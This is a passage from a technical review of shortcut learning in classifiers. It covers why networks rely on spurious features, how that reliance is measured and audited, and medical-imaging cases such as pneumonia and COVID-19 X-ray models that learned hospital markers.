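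They explain which feature a classifier follows by counting the training cases it would have to memorize. A classifier that follows the spurious feature must memorize the conflicting cases, where that feature points to the wrong label, while one that follows a noisy core feature must memorize the cases where noise hides the right answer, which are a fixed share of the training set. The squared norm of the weights grows with the number of memorized cases, so when conflicting cases are rare enough, following the spurious feature needs smaller weights. In one setting, with at least 2,000 aligned cases for each conflicting one and an almost noiseless spurious feature, they prove that a sufficiently overparameterized classifier gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. The reweighted classifier without extra features for memorizing gets less than a quarter wrong.

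In their simulations, when 90% of cases were aligned and the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for large models. But large models did better than all the small ones when the groups were equally common, or when the researchers made the spurious feature noisy enough.

In Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, ordinary training, without the extra weight on rare groups, gave poor worst-group accuracy at every model size. Overparameterization therefore removes the benefit of reweighting in these experiments but does not start the reliance on spurious features. This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' result, in which a classifier with fewer parameters than examples also failed. Both papers' theorems require enough capacity to memorize the exceptions. In Puli and colleagues' theorem, the number of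 random values has to grow with the number of conflicting cases, not with the size of the training set, so a classifier can have enough capacity long before it is overparameterized.

A model's size alone can also create reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli study a model that passes its inputs through a large layer of fixed random weights and trains only the last layer. When this layer is much wider than the number of examples, the model makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty, even if the developer sets λ to zero. With 2,000 examples, 800 input features and a common activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit), this hidden penalty was about 0.05 and the model relied on the spurious features. Using a nearly linear activation function instead reduced the penalty to about 0.005 and almost eliminated the reliance.

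### Simple features

In the explanations so far, a linear rule can use the core feature as easily as the spurious one. But the outline of a cow is a much more complicated pattern than a patch of green. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to produce models that use the simpler of several predictive features.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If high values mean one class and low values the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four.

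Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which was enough to predict every label. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which removed the information it carried about the labels. The networks did no better than guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the banded features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was removed from the training data, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

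Shah and colleagues found the same result with images. They placed a handwritten digit above each photograph, using a 0 for cars and a 1 for trucks. Four standard networks classified these images perfectly by the digit alone, and swapping the photographs had no effect on their predictions. One of the networks scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

A further experiment shows that networks can rely on a simple feature even when other features predict the label better. The simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each seven-band feature always predicted it. Fully connected networks scored between 98% and 99.9% in training and about 95% on new data, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. They had evidently memorized most of the training examples that the simple feature misclassified.

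Shah and colleagues also prove, for a network with one hidden layer, that a few training steps give the simple feature a far larger weight than a three-band feature. Puli and colleagues object that such results describe the beginning of training and do not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. Memorization may explain this, because once the loss on the exceptions is near zero, it does little to push the weights towards another feature.

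The backgrounds and textures in real images may be simple in this sense, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence comes from partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

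Bombari and Mondelli define simplicity differently, in a way that works on ordinary pixels. They treat a set of features as simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as in a background whose pixels change together. In their experiment with boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, they spread the background's variation more evenly over its directions while correcting for its overall size. Reliance on the background fell as it became less simple.

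### Available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often mixed. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it points to the right label in training. Its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input, for instance because it is large, is repeated across many pixels, or takes little computation to read. They measure a model's reliance on the less predictive feature and subtract the Bayes-optimal predictor's reliance on it, which leaves the reliance that the statistics of the data do not justify.

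In one test, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input. A nonlinear network relied on the shortcut more than was optimal, by 0.53 on a scale whose maximum is 1. The excess was larger in deeper networks and close to zero in linear ones. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. When one shape was four times as available as the other, the network relied too much on it even if it was less predictive.

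Their theory predicts which feature has the advantage. Let a be a feature's scale in the input, and μ the distance of each class's mean from zero in units of the feature's standard deviation. A larger μ means higher predictivity. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), the prediction is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. However, the proof approximates the network in several ways, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The result doesn't show whether the advantage is big enough to matter.

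For linear networks, the same analysis finds that scale has no effect. This seems to contradict the result from Puli and colleagues' linear classifier, where the shortcut was ten times as large as the core feature. The results differ because of the data. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, no linear rule could fit every example, so training had a single best solution. In that case, making a feature ten times larger makes its weight ten times smaller and leaves the predictions unchanged. When many rules fit the data perfectly, training selects the one with the smallest weights, which favors large features because they need only small weights.

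Hermann and colleagues also tested availability on Waterbirds images, in versions where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted fell far more than it would have for a Bayes-optimal predictor. Accuracy on those pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background. These changes did not alter the association between background and label, which is good evidence that predictivity alone does not explain reliance on backgrounds.

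*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability from a trained model and its data instead of setting it in the input. This estimate rose with a shortcut's correlation with the label, so it does not cleanly separate availability from correlation. On Waterbirds, the measure gave higher availability to a shortcut that could be learned faster than the true label, but it could not detect a second shortcut that networks learned later. Availability is therefore more useful as a variable that experimenters control than as a score for finding shortcuts in an unfamiliar dataset.

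### Which explanation applies when

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) compared several of these conditions using small artificial datasets. In each dataset, the spurious feature had its usual link to the label in some cases, and the experimenters had broken that link in others. When a straight line on the core feature separated the classes, ordinary training was robust until about 99% of the data had the usual link. This does not refute the theorems of Nagarajan et al. and Puli et al., because the inputs had only two dimensions and contained no random values that a model could use to memorize exceptions.

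Model size had opposite effects in their two harder tasks. When the core feature determined the label through a complicated boundary, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature, presumably because they could represent the boundary. When the classes overlapped, so the core feature did not always determine the label, larger networks relied more on the spurious feature, especially if it mismatched the label in only a few cases. The second result agrees with Sagawa and colleagues, whose theory also assumes a noisy core feature. Training in both tasks put the matching and mismatching cases in separate batches, so the comparison may not carry over to ordinary training.

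| Condition | Why training uses the spurious feature | What would weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature adds information that a noisy core feature lacks | It lowers the error that training minimizes | A less noisy core feature, or a weaker correlation |
| The core features suffice, but the labels are noisy and a penalty limits the weights | Splitting the weight between correlated features is cheaper | No penalty, with many more examples than features |
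| The core feature suffices, and the model can memorize a few conflicting cases | Following the shortcut and memorizing exceptions needs smaller weights | More conflicting cases, or less room to memorize |
| The core feature suffices, and following the shortcut would not need smaller weights | Early steps absorb the correlation, which then fades very slowly | Balanced groups, or extremely long training |
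| The core feature is more complicated or harder to extract | Training fits the simpler or more available feature first | A less prominent spurious feature, or a model that can represent the core feature |

These conditions can occur together. In Waterbirds, few training images show a bird against a mismatched background, the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird, and a ResNet-50 can fit every training image. Hermann and colleagues varied the background and showed that its availability contributes to the model's reliance on it. However, shrinking the background may also reduce the benefit of memorizing the exceptions, so the experiment cannot determine how much each cause contributes.

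## How reliance on a spurious feature is detected and measured

A developer can use these conditions to guess that a model relies on a spurious feature, but only a measurement can confirm it. Ordinary test accuracy can't confirm it and may even favour the worse model, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues show in *Feature salience* (2026). They trained three networks on photographs of cats and dogs. For the first network, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. For the second, half the photographs of each animal had it, and for the third, none did.

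The table gives their results as AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing would score 50%.

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: unrelated to animal | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Unrelated to animal | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Absent | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

A developer whose photographs all came from the first source would choose the first network, which leads by 3.6 points on those photographs but trails by 9.6 points where the watermark is unrelated to the animal. An ordinary test shows how well a model will work as long as its cases keep coming from the same source. Across 13 clinical datasets, *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* found that such tests overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average.

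### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that models that were more accurate on ordinary test data, which resembles the training data, were usually also more accurate on data from elsewhere. When one accuracy is plotted against the other, the models lie close to a rising line, so researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". If this pattern always held, the model with the best ordinary test score would also be the best choice after a shift.

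Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced the opposite pattern. They trained networks on versions of coloured MNIST with different shares of wrong labels, until the networks fitted every training label. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When 0% or 15% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data rose together. At 20% or 25%, the networks that did better on ordinary data did worse on shifted data.

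They repeated the test with more than 400 networks that classified objects in satellite images, where the region was the spurious feature. With a label-noise probability of 0.5 and a perfect fit to the training labels, the line sloped downwards. It sloped upwards without noise and, less clearly, when the labels were noisy but training stopped short of a perfect fit. So spurious features alone did not reverse the slope, although a further experiment suggests that they were necessary for the reversal in these datasets.

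The explanation is similar to the one in the previous section for how networks memorize exceptions. A network that fits every training label must also fit the incorrect ones. The core features predict a different label for those examples, so the network gives weight to irrelevant features that happen to distinguish them. These weights do little harm on ordinary data, but a shift can change many irrelevant features at once in ways that push the prediction toward the wrong label.

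Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features. The weights on them have sizes between τ and M, and the shift moves the features against their weights by γ on average, with a spread of σ. The core features stay as they were. If no input in the positive class has a margin above C, and C is at most τγk, then the chance that the shift reverses the answer for such an input is at least

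$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

When τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the chance of an error is at least 46% with 20 irrelevant features and at least 94% with 40.

This is also why more training data can lower accuracy after a shift. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize, and the classifier gives weight to more irrelevant features. In simulations with 300 features, only one of them useful, and 20% of labels wrong, larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift, whereas with no wrong labels they raised both. The line reversed only when the direction of the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction opposite the weights.

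Even a rising line is weak evidence that models ignore a spurious feature, because the slope shows only which models are better after the shift, and all of them may be inaccurate. In the coloured MNIST experiment, the line still rose at 15% noise, but accuracy on shifted data was only about 54%, compared with more than 85% without noise. The line is also uninformative if the second test set keeps the link between the spurious feature and the label. For example, a classifier that relies on the background would have high accuracy on both the original test set and new photographs of cows on grass.

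### Accuracy by group

The simplest way to find differences that average accuracy hides is to compare accuracy between groups, as in the first section's table of cows and camels. Even when someone has suspected and recorded the right feature, small groups give very uncertain results. If a model correctly classifies 15 of 25 cows on sand, its measured accuracy is 60%, but a standard 95% interval runs from 41% to 77%. This problem is common in practice. *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld*, a Dutch news report from ICT&health, describes a review in which Shannon Walston and colleagues at Osaka Metropolitan University examined 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients and the model's performance for any demographic group. Among the datasets in studies of tuberculosis detection, 67% risked having too few patients to compare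 men with women.

The lowest measured accuracy among many groups tends to understate the true worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of sixteen groups, and each group has 50 test cases. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 70% by chance alone. A developer who reports worst-group accuracy should therefore measure the worst group again on new cases.

A real gap still doesn't establish its cause, as the CelebA example showed.

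### Changing only the suspected feature

An editing test measures reliance directly. The tester changes only the suspected feature in each input and counts how many predictions change. For a photograph of a cow, this might mean pasting the cow onto sand. The test works only if the edit leaves everything else unchanged, including the true label.

With text, a word is hard to remove without disturbing the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use two language models for this. One rewrites the text to remove a suspected pattern, a short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and the other language model judges whether the meaning has survived. If the rewrite fails, the first model tries again with feedback. They then compare the classifier's probability for the suspected label ỹ before and after the edit:

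$$\Delta p = p(\tilde{y}\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(\tilde{y}\mid x).$$

They count the classifier as using the pattern if removing the pattern lowers this probability, on average, by a statistically significant amount that exceeds a set minimum.

This partly solves the problem with "not" from the second section. Rewriting "the differential will not grow" as "the differential will shrink or stay the same" removes the negation word but keeps the meaning. If the classifier then assigns a lower probability to "contradiction", it was responding to the word as well as the meaning.

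When a text contains several suspected patterns, however, the procedure by default removes them together and attributes the combined effect to each one. On one of the datasets, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removes one pattern and keeps the others. The average change can mislead too, because increases and decreases cancel out, so a tester should also report the share of predictions that flipped.

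The choice of replacement also matters, because removing a cue from every input can make reliance on it look smaller than it is. In the cat and dog experiment, the network that had learned the watermark reached an AUROC of 86.3% when no picture had a watermark, but only 79.0% when watermarks were unrelated to the animal. This is probably because a missing watermark pushes every picture towards "cat" by a similar amount, which hardly changes how the network ranks the pictures, and AUROC depends only on that ranking.

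Editing can also introduce new cues, such as a visible outline around the pasted animal. Pasting a cow from one meadow onto another is a useful control, since any errors there come from the editing.

### Auditing the data before training

An audit looks for possible shortcuts in the data before anyone trains the final model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose a method called G-AUDIT, which gives every recorded attribute A two scores. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label Y, and *detectability* is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input:

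$$\text{utility}=I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),\qquad \text{detectability}=I(A;\hat{A}).$$

I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing the other. A separate network predicts the attribute from the input. The researchers scale the scores and adjust them for chance. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can detect it in the input.

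To calculate detectability, they divide the data into parts and predict the attribute in each part with a network trained on the others. If the label causes the input, they also train a separate network for each label. A single network for all labels could predict the clinic by detecting malignancy if one clinic supplied most of the malignant lesions. If the input causes the label, they skip this step, because comparing only cases with the same label can create associations that don't otherwise exist. For example, among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have been ill, even if wounds and illness are unrelated in general.

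They audited a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, in which the task was to separate malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height, image width and year rank highest, probably because they indicate the camera or the clinic. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the pixels must still have contained traces of the original format.

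A utility of 0.05 is large enough to matter. With two equally common labels and a two-valued attribute, it means the attribute matches the label about 63% of the time. To measure how much damage a given utility could do, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark that is always visible, vary how often it agrees with the label in training, and test with the mark always indicating the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of year, height or width, AUROC fell by about 0.2.

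That figure is an approximate worst case for a single attribute. A real model may ignore the attribute, or it may combine several related ones and lose more. The audit covers only recorded attributes, and an expert still has to decide which of them are legitimate, because core features normally have high utility and detectability too.

*Data AUDIT* (2023) tested an earlier version of the method by inserting artefacts into medical images and training hundreds of models. Because the researchers had made the artefacts, they could compare each model's performance with and without them. The audit reliably found the artefacts that biased the models, including nearly invisible ones.

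Some auditors instead check whether a trained model's internal representation encodes an attribute, but this is poor evidence that the model relies on it. In the skin-lesion data, a new last layer on top of the trained diagnostic network could predict sex fairly well, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.77. Yet sex had a utility of only 0.003, so the network could gain almost nothing from using it.

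*ShortKit-ML* combines several tests of this kind. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of its twelve methods falsely detected one. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but would also miss a weak shortcut that only five of the twelve detected.

### Searching for cues nobody has named

Group tests, edits and audits all start from a list of suspected spurious features. *UNMASK* tries to generate that list. Ravuru and Srivastava give a language model batches of training texts without their labels and ask for surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so the same definition can be used at every later step.

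Researchers can look for possible spurious features by keeping patterns that predict a label significantly more often than chance in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. In MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. This correlation doesn't show that a model trained on the data relies on the word, since the model might still ignore it.

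A screening step can check this with little effort. It measures how often the classifier answers "contradiction" on texts that contain "never" but have a different correct label. If the classifier does so significantly more often than on texts without the word, the editing test comes next. Screening alone isn't enough, because texts with "never" may be confusing for other reasons.

Of ten candidate patterns from MultiNLI, the edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, used nine and that its successor RoBERTa used six. BERT relied on patterns linked to "contradiction" that RoBERTa did not rely on. Both models had trained on the same data, so an audit of the data could not have shown this difference. On film-review sentiment, the procedure found no pattern that the classifier used.

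Such a result can't rule out shortcuts in general, because the search finds only those that the language model suggests and can write as a rule about words or structure. It would probably miss a shortcut spread over hundreds of weak cues, like the faint pixels in the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues.

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, search among a model's input features by comparing environments. For each environment e, they replace feature j in every case with a value drawn from a fixed reference environment and measure the average change in the output, S_j(e). Their normalised sensitivity ratio is

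$$\text{NSR}_j=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_e[S_j(e)]}{\big(\operatorname{mean}_e[S_j(e)]\big)^2}.$$

The ratio is zero if the replacement changes the output by an average of 2 in each of three environments, and one sixth if the average changes are 1, 2 and 3.

For a linear model, they prove that the ratio is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one, under strict assumptions. There must be at least three environments, at unequal distances from the reference. With two environments shifted equally far in opposite directions, the ratio is zero for spurious features too. The model must also give every feature a nonzero weight. Finally, the causal features must have the same distribution in every environment, while the spurious ones shift. If patients at one hospital are older, for example, age will get a positive ratio even if it affects the outcome.

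The method separated the two kinds of feature perfectly on artificial data with at least five environments and large enough shifts. On real bicycle-hire data, it recovered six of the eight features the researchers regard as causal. Temperature differed by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between the environments in these data, so under the theory its ratio should be positive, even though weather plainly affects cycling.

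Another limitation, which follows from the proof, is that the ratio doesn't measure how much a model relies on a feature. In a linear model, S_j(e) is the size of the feature's weight times a number that depends only on the data, and the weight cancels out of the ratio. A feature therefore gets the same ratio whether its weight is 0.01 or 10. Vlontzos and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the ratio also detects spurious features that the model uses only weakly. The ratio identifies features whose distribution changes between environments, but a developer still needs S_j(e) itself to see how much the model uses them.

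### Why attribution maps can mislead

An attribution map colours each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to the prediction. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps to argue that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. A developer who sees a bright patch over a watermark will naturally conclude that the model has learned a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues used their cat and dog networks to test that inference. They ran five attribution methods on test pictures with and without the watermark and compared the average importance of the watermarked area with that of the whole image. If the attribution maps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly for the network whose training pictures had it mostly on dogs.

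The watermark area stood out in the importance maps for all three networks, including the one trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

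The experiment covers one type of network and mostly one kind of mark, so other shortcuts may be easier to detect. It still undermines the usual inference that a bright patch means the network has learned the shortcut, because the same patch appeared whether or not it had. A network may also use an uninformative watermark to recognize the animal more accurately. If the mark covers part of the animal, estimating what the mark has added helps the network detect the animal underneath.

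*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* found that explanation maps stayed highly stable under small changes to the image for both correct and incorrect predictions, so a stable map doesn't show that a prediction is correct. A bright patch on a map can suggest which feature to edit, but the evidence that the model relies on that feature has to come from testing whether the edit changes the prediction.

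### Why detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss the problem

Some systems have a detector that is supposed to flag any input unlike the training data, so that a person can take over. It gives each input a familiarity score and accepts those above a threshold, usually set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. If the classifier was trained only on birds, the detector should flag a photo of a boat on a lake. But if the classifier has learned to use water as a sign of a waterbird, the photo may score above the threshold.

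*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) tested out-of-distribution detection on Waterbirds. In the training data, 70% of the birds had the matching background. The out-of-distribution images were pictures of land and water without birds, and unrelated pictures such as house numbers and indoor scenes.

| What the detector uses | Bird-free landscapes wrongly accepted | Unrelated pictures wrongly accepted |
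|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Energy score, from all the class scores | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Distance from each class in the network's features | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Correlations among the network's features | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The detectors that use the network's internal state caught nearly all the unrelated pictures but accepted most of the landscapes. The classifier labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

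With the energy score, the detector accepted 59.9% of the landscapes when background and bird were unrelated in training, and 74.4% when they matched in 90% of the training images. Ming and colleagues conclude that the correlation makes detection worse, but the results varied by about 12 points between their four runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The detector accepted about 60% of the landscapes even without any correlation, so familiar scenery must also cause errors on its own.

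Even a perfect detector of this kind would not help with a picture of a cow on sand. The detector should accept the picture because a cow is one of the classes the model should recognize.

### When benchmarks disagree

Researchers compare remedies by their worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, but Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the rankings often differ between benchmarks. In published results for 22 methods, rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and methods that ranked higher on Waterbirds tended to rank lower on NICO++, another image benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains a network's last layer, was second worst on NICO++.

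Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

For the last criterion, they need to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on rare groups, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

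$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{ordinary model})}.$$

A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. A benchmark's convergent validity is how quickly its agreement with other benchmarks falls as their K values move away from its own.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of accuracy between groups (points) | Spread between methods (points) | Convergent validity |
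|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (image backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
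| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations. ImageNetBG fails all three criteria, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check. Its nominal spurious feature is geography, which a model can hardly detect, so its failure supports the method.

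The line between passing and failing is not sharp. Animals vs. Plants passes on discriminative power with a spread of 2.96 points, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. A benchmark's convergent validity also depends on which other benchmarks it is compared with. Bell and colleagues added Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Waterbirds and Citybirds share the highest score, probably in part because they resemble each other.

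A dataset can fail the criteria even when models rely on the feature. ImageNetBG draws on the same image collection as ImageNet-9, and Moayeri and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 lost accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the backgrounds were random. Testing with edited pictures revealed a reliance on the background that comparing groups did not.

Bell and colleagues recommend that developers choosing a remedy look at results on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own data. Calculating K requires a record of the spurious feature for every case, and the researchers' tests show that errors in those records make K less reliable.

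## What has been found in medical systems and large models

Some of the clearest cases outside research benchmarks come from hospitals. Disease rates, scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and all of them leave traces in medical images. A model can learn to identify where an image came from and use that to predict disease.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for testing. Labels taken from radiologists' reports marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

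These rates are so far apart that the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis well. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the positive images in the first two collections but only 20% of the negative ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUROC of 86.1%.

| Training data | New images from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
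|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 80.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| Both | 93.1% | – | 81.5% |

Most of the apparent gain in the joint model's 93.1% comes from telling the hospitals apart rather than from more data. Within Mount Sinai the joint model scored 80.5%, and within NIH 73.3%, about the same as the single-hospital models. Its score dropped to 81.5% in Indiana, but that was no worse than the other two models did there and possibly better, although Indiana had only 39 positive images and the 95% interval runs from 74.5% to 88.5%. So pooling the data mainly inflated the internal score and didn't visibly damage the model.

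A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Both hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% / 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
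| 5% / 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% / 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

When disease rates were equal across the hospitals, the model did as well on the Indiana data as on the internal data. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the internal score was, and in all four sets with unequal rates the model did significantly worse on the Indiana data than on the internal data. It is less certain whether the Indiana scores themselves fell, since each has a margin of error of about nine points.

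The researchers trained a network, separate from these pneumonia models, to identify the hospital each image came from. This was the network that picked out the metal token described in the second section, a marker for left or right. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

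Training and testing in a single hospital would not have solved the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the inpatients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients.

Some of the difference between hospitals may come from a change in labelling (see the third section) rather than from disease. Mount Sinai images were labelled positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other collections used.

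Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that testing at other hospitals would not reveal. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube in the X-ray because they have already been treated. A model that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in undiagnosed patients, who need the model most.

### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). It had 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

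The models did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Spanish data and expected a smaller loss, because its positive and negative images came from the same region. Those models also did well on their own data and poorly on the other set. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times, so their sources were less similar than they had seemed.

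A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses shortcuts, because the new images could be harder to classify. DeGrave and colleagues tested some other explanations and found the same drop in simpler models. They also found it when they tested models only on positives in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which rules out normal-looking lungs in the Spanish patients as the explanation.

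For their most direct evidence, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the models could respond to markers and posture but give little indication of how often these features decided a diagnosis.

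The models may also have relied on shortcuts for some of the remaining performance. In both datasets, networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much each cue contributed.

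Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models, modeled on published ones, and found that the choice of architecture mattered much less than the data. Later work on the datasets supports this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The result covers only those cues. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positives from one of these three collections, and this caused a problem when they combined them with negatives from elsewhere.

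### Predicting mutations from cancer slides

The shortcuts in X-rays came mostly from equipment and data collection, but in cancer pathology the misleading cue can be a real property of the tumour.

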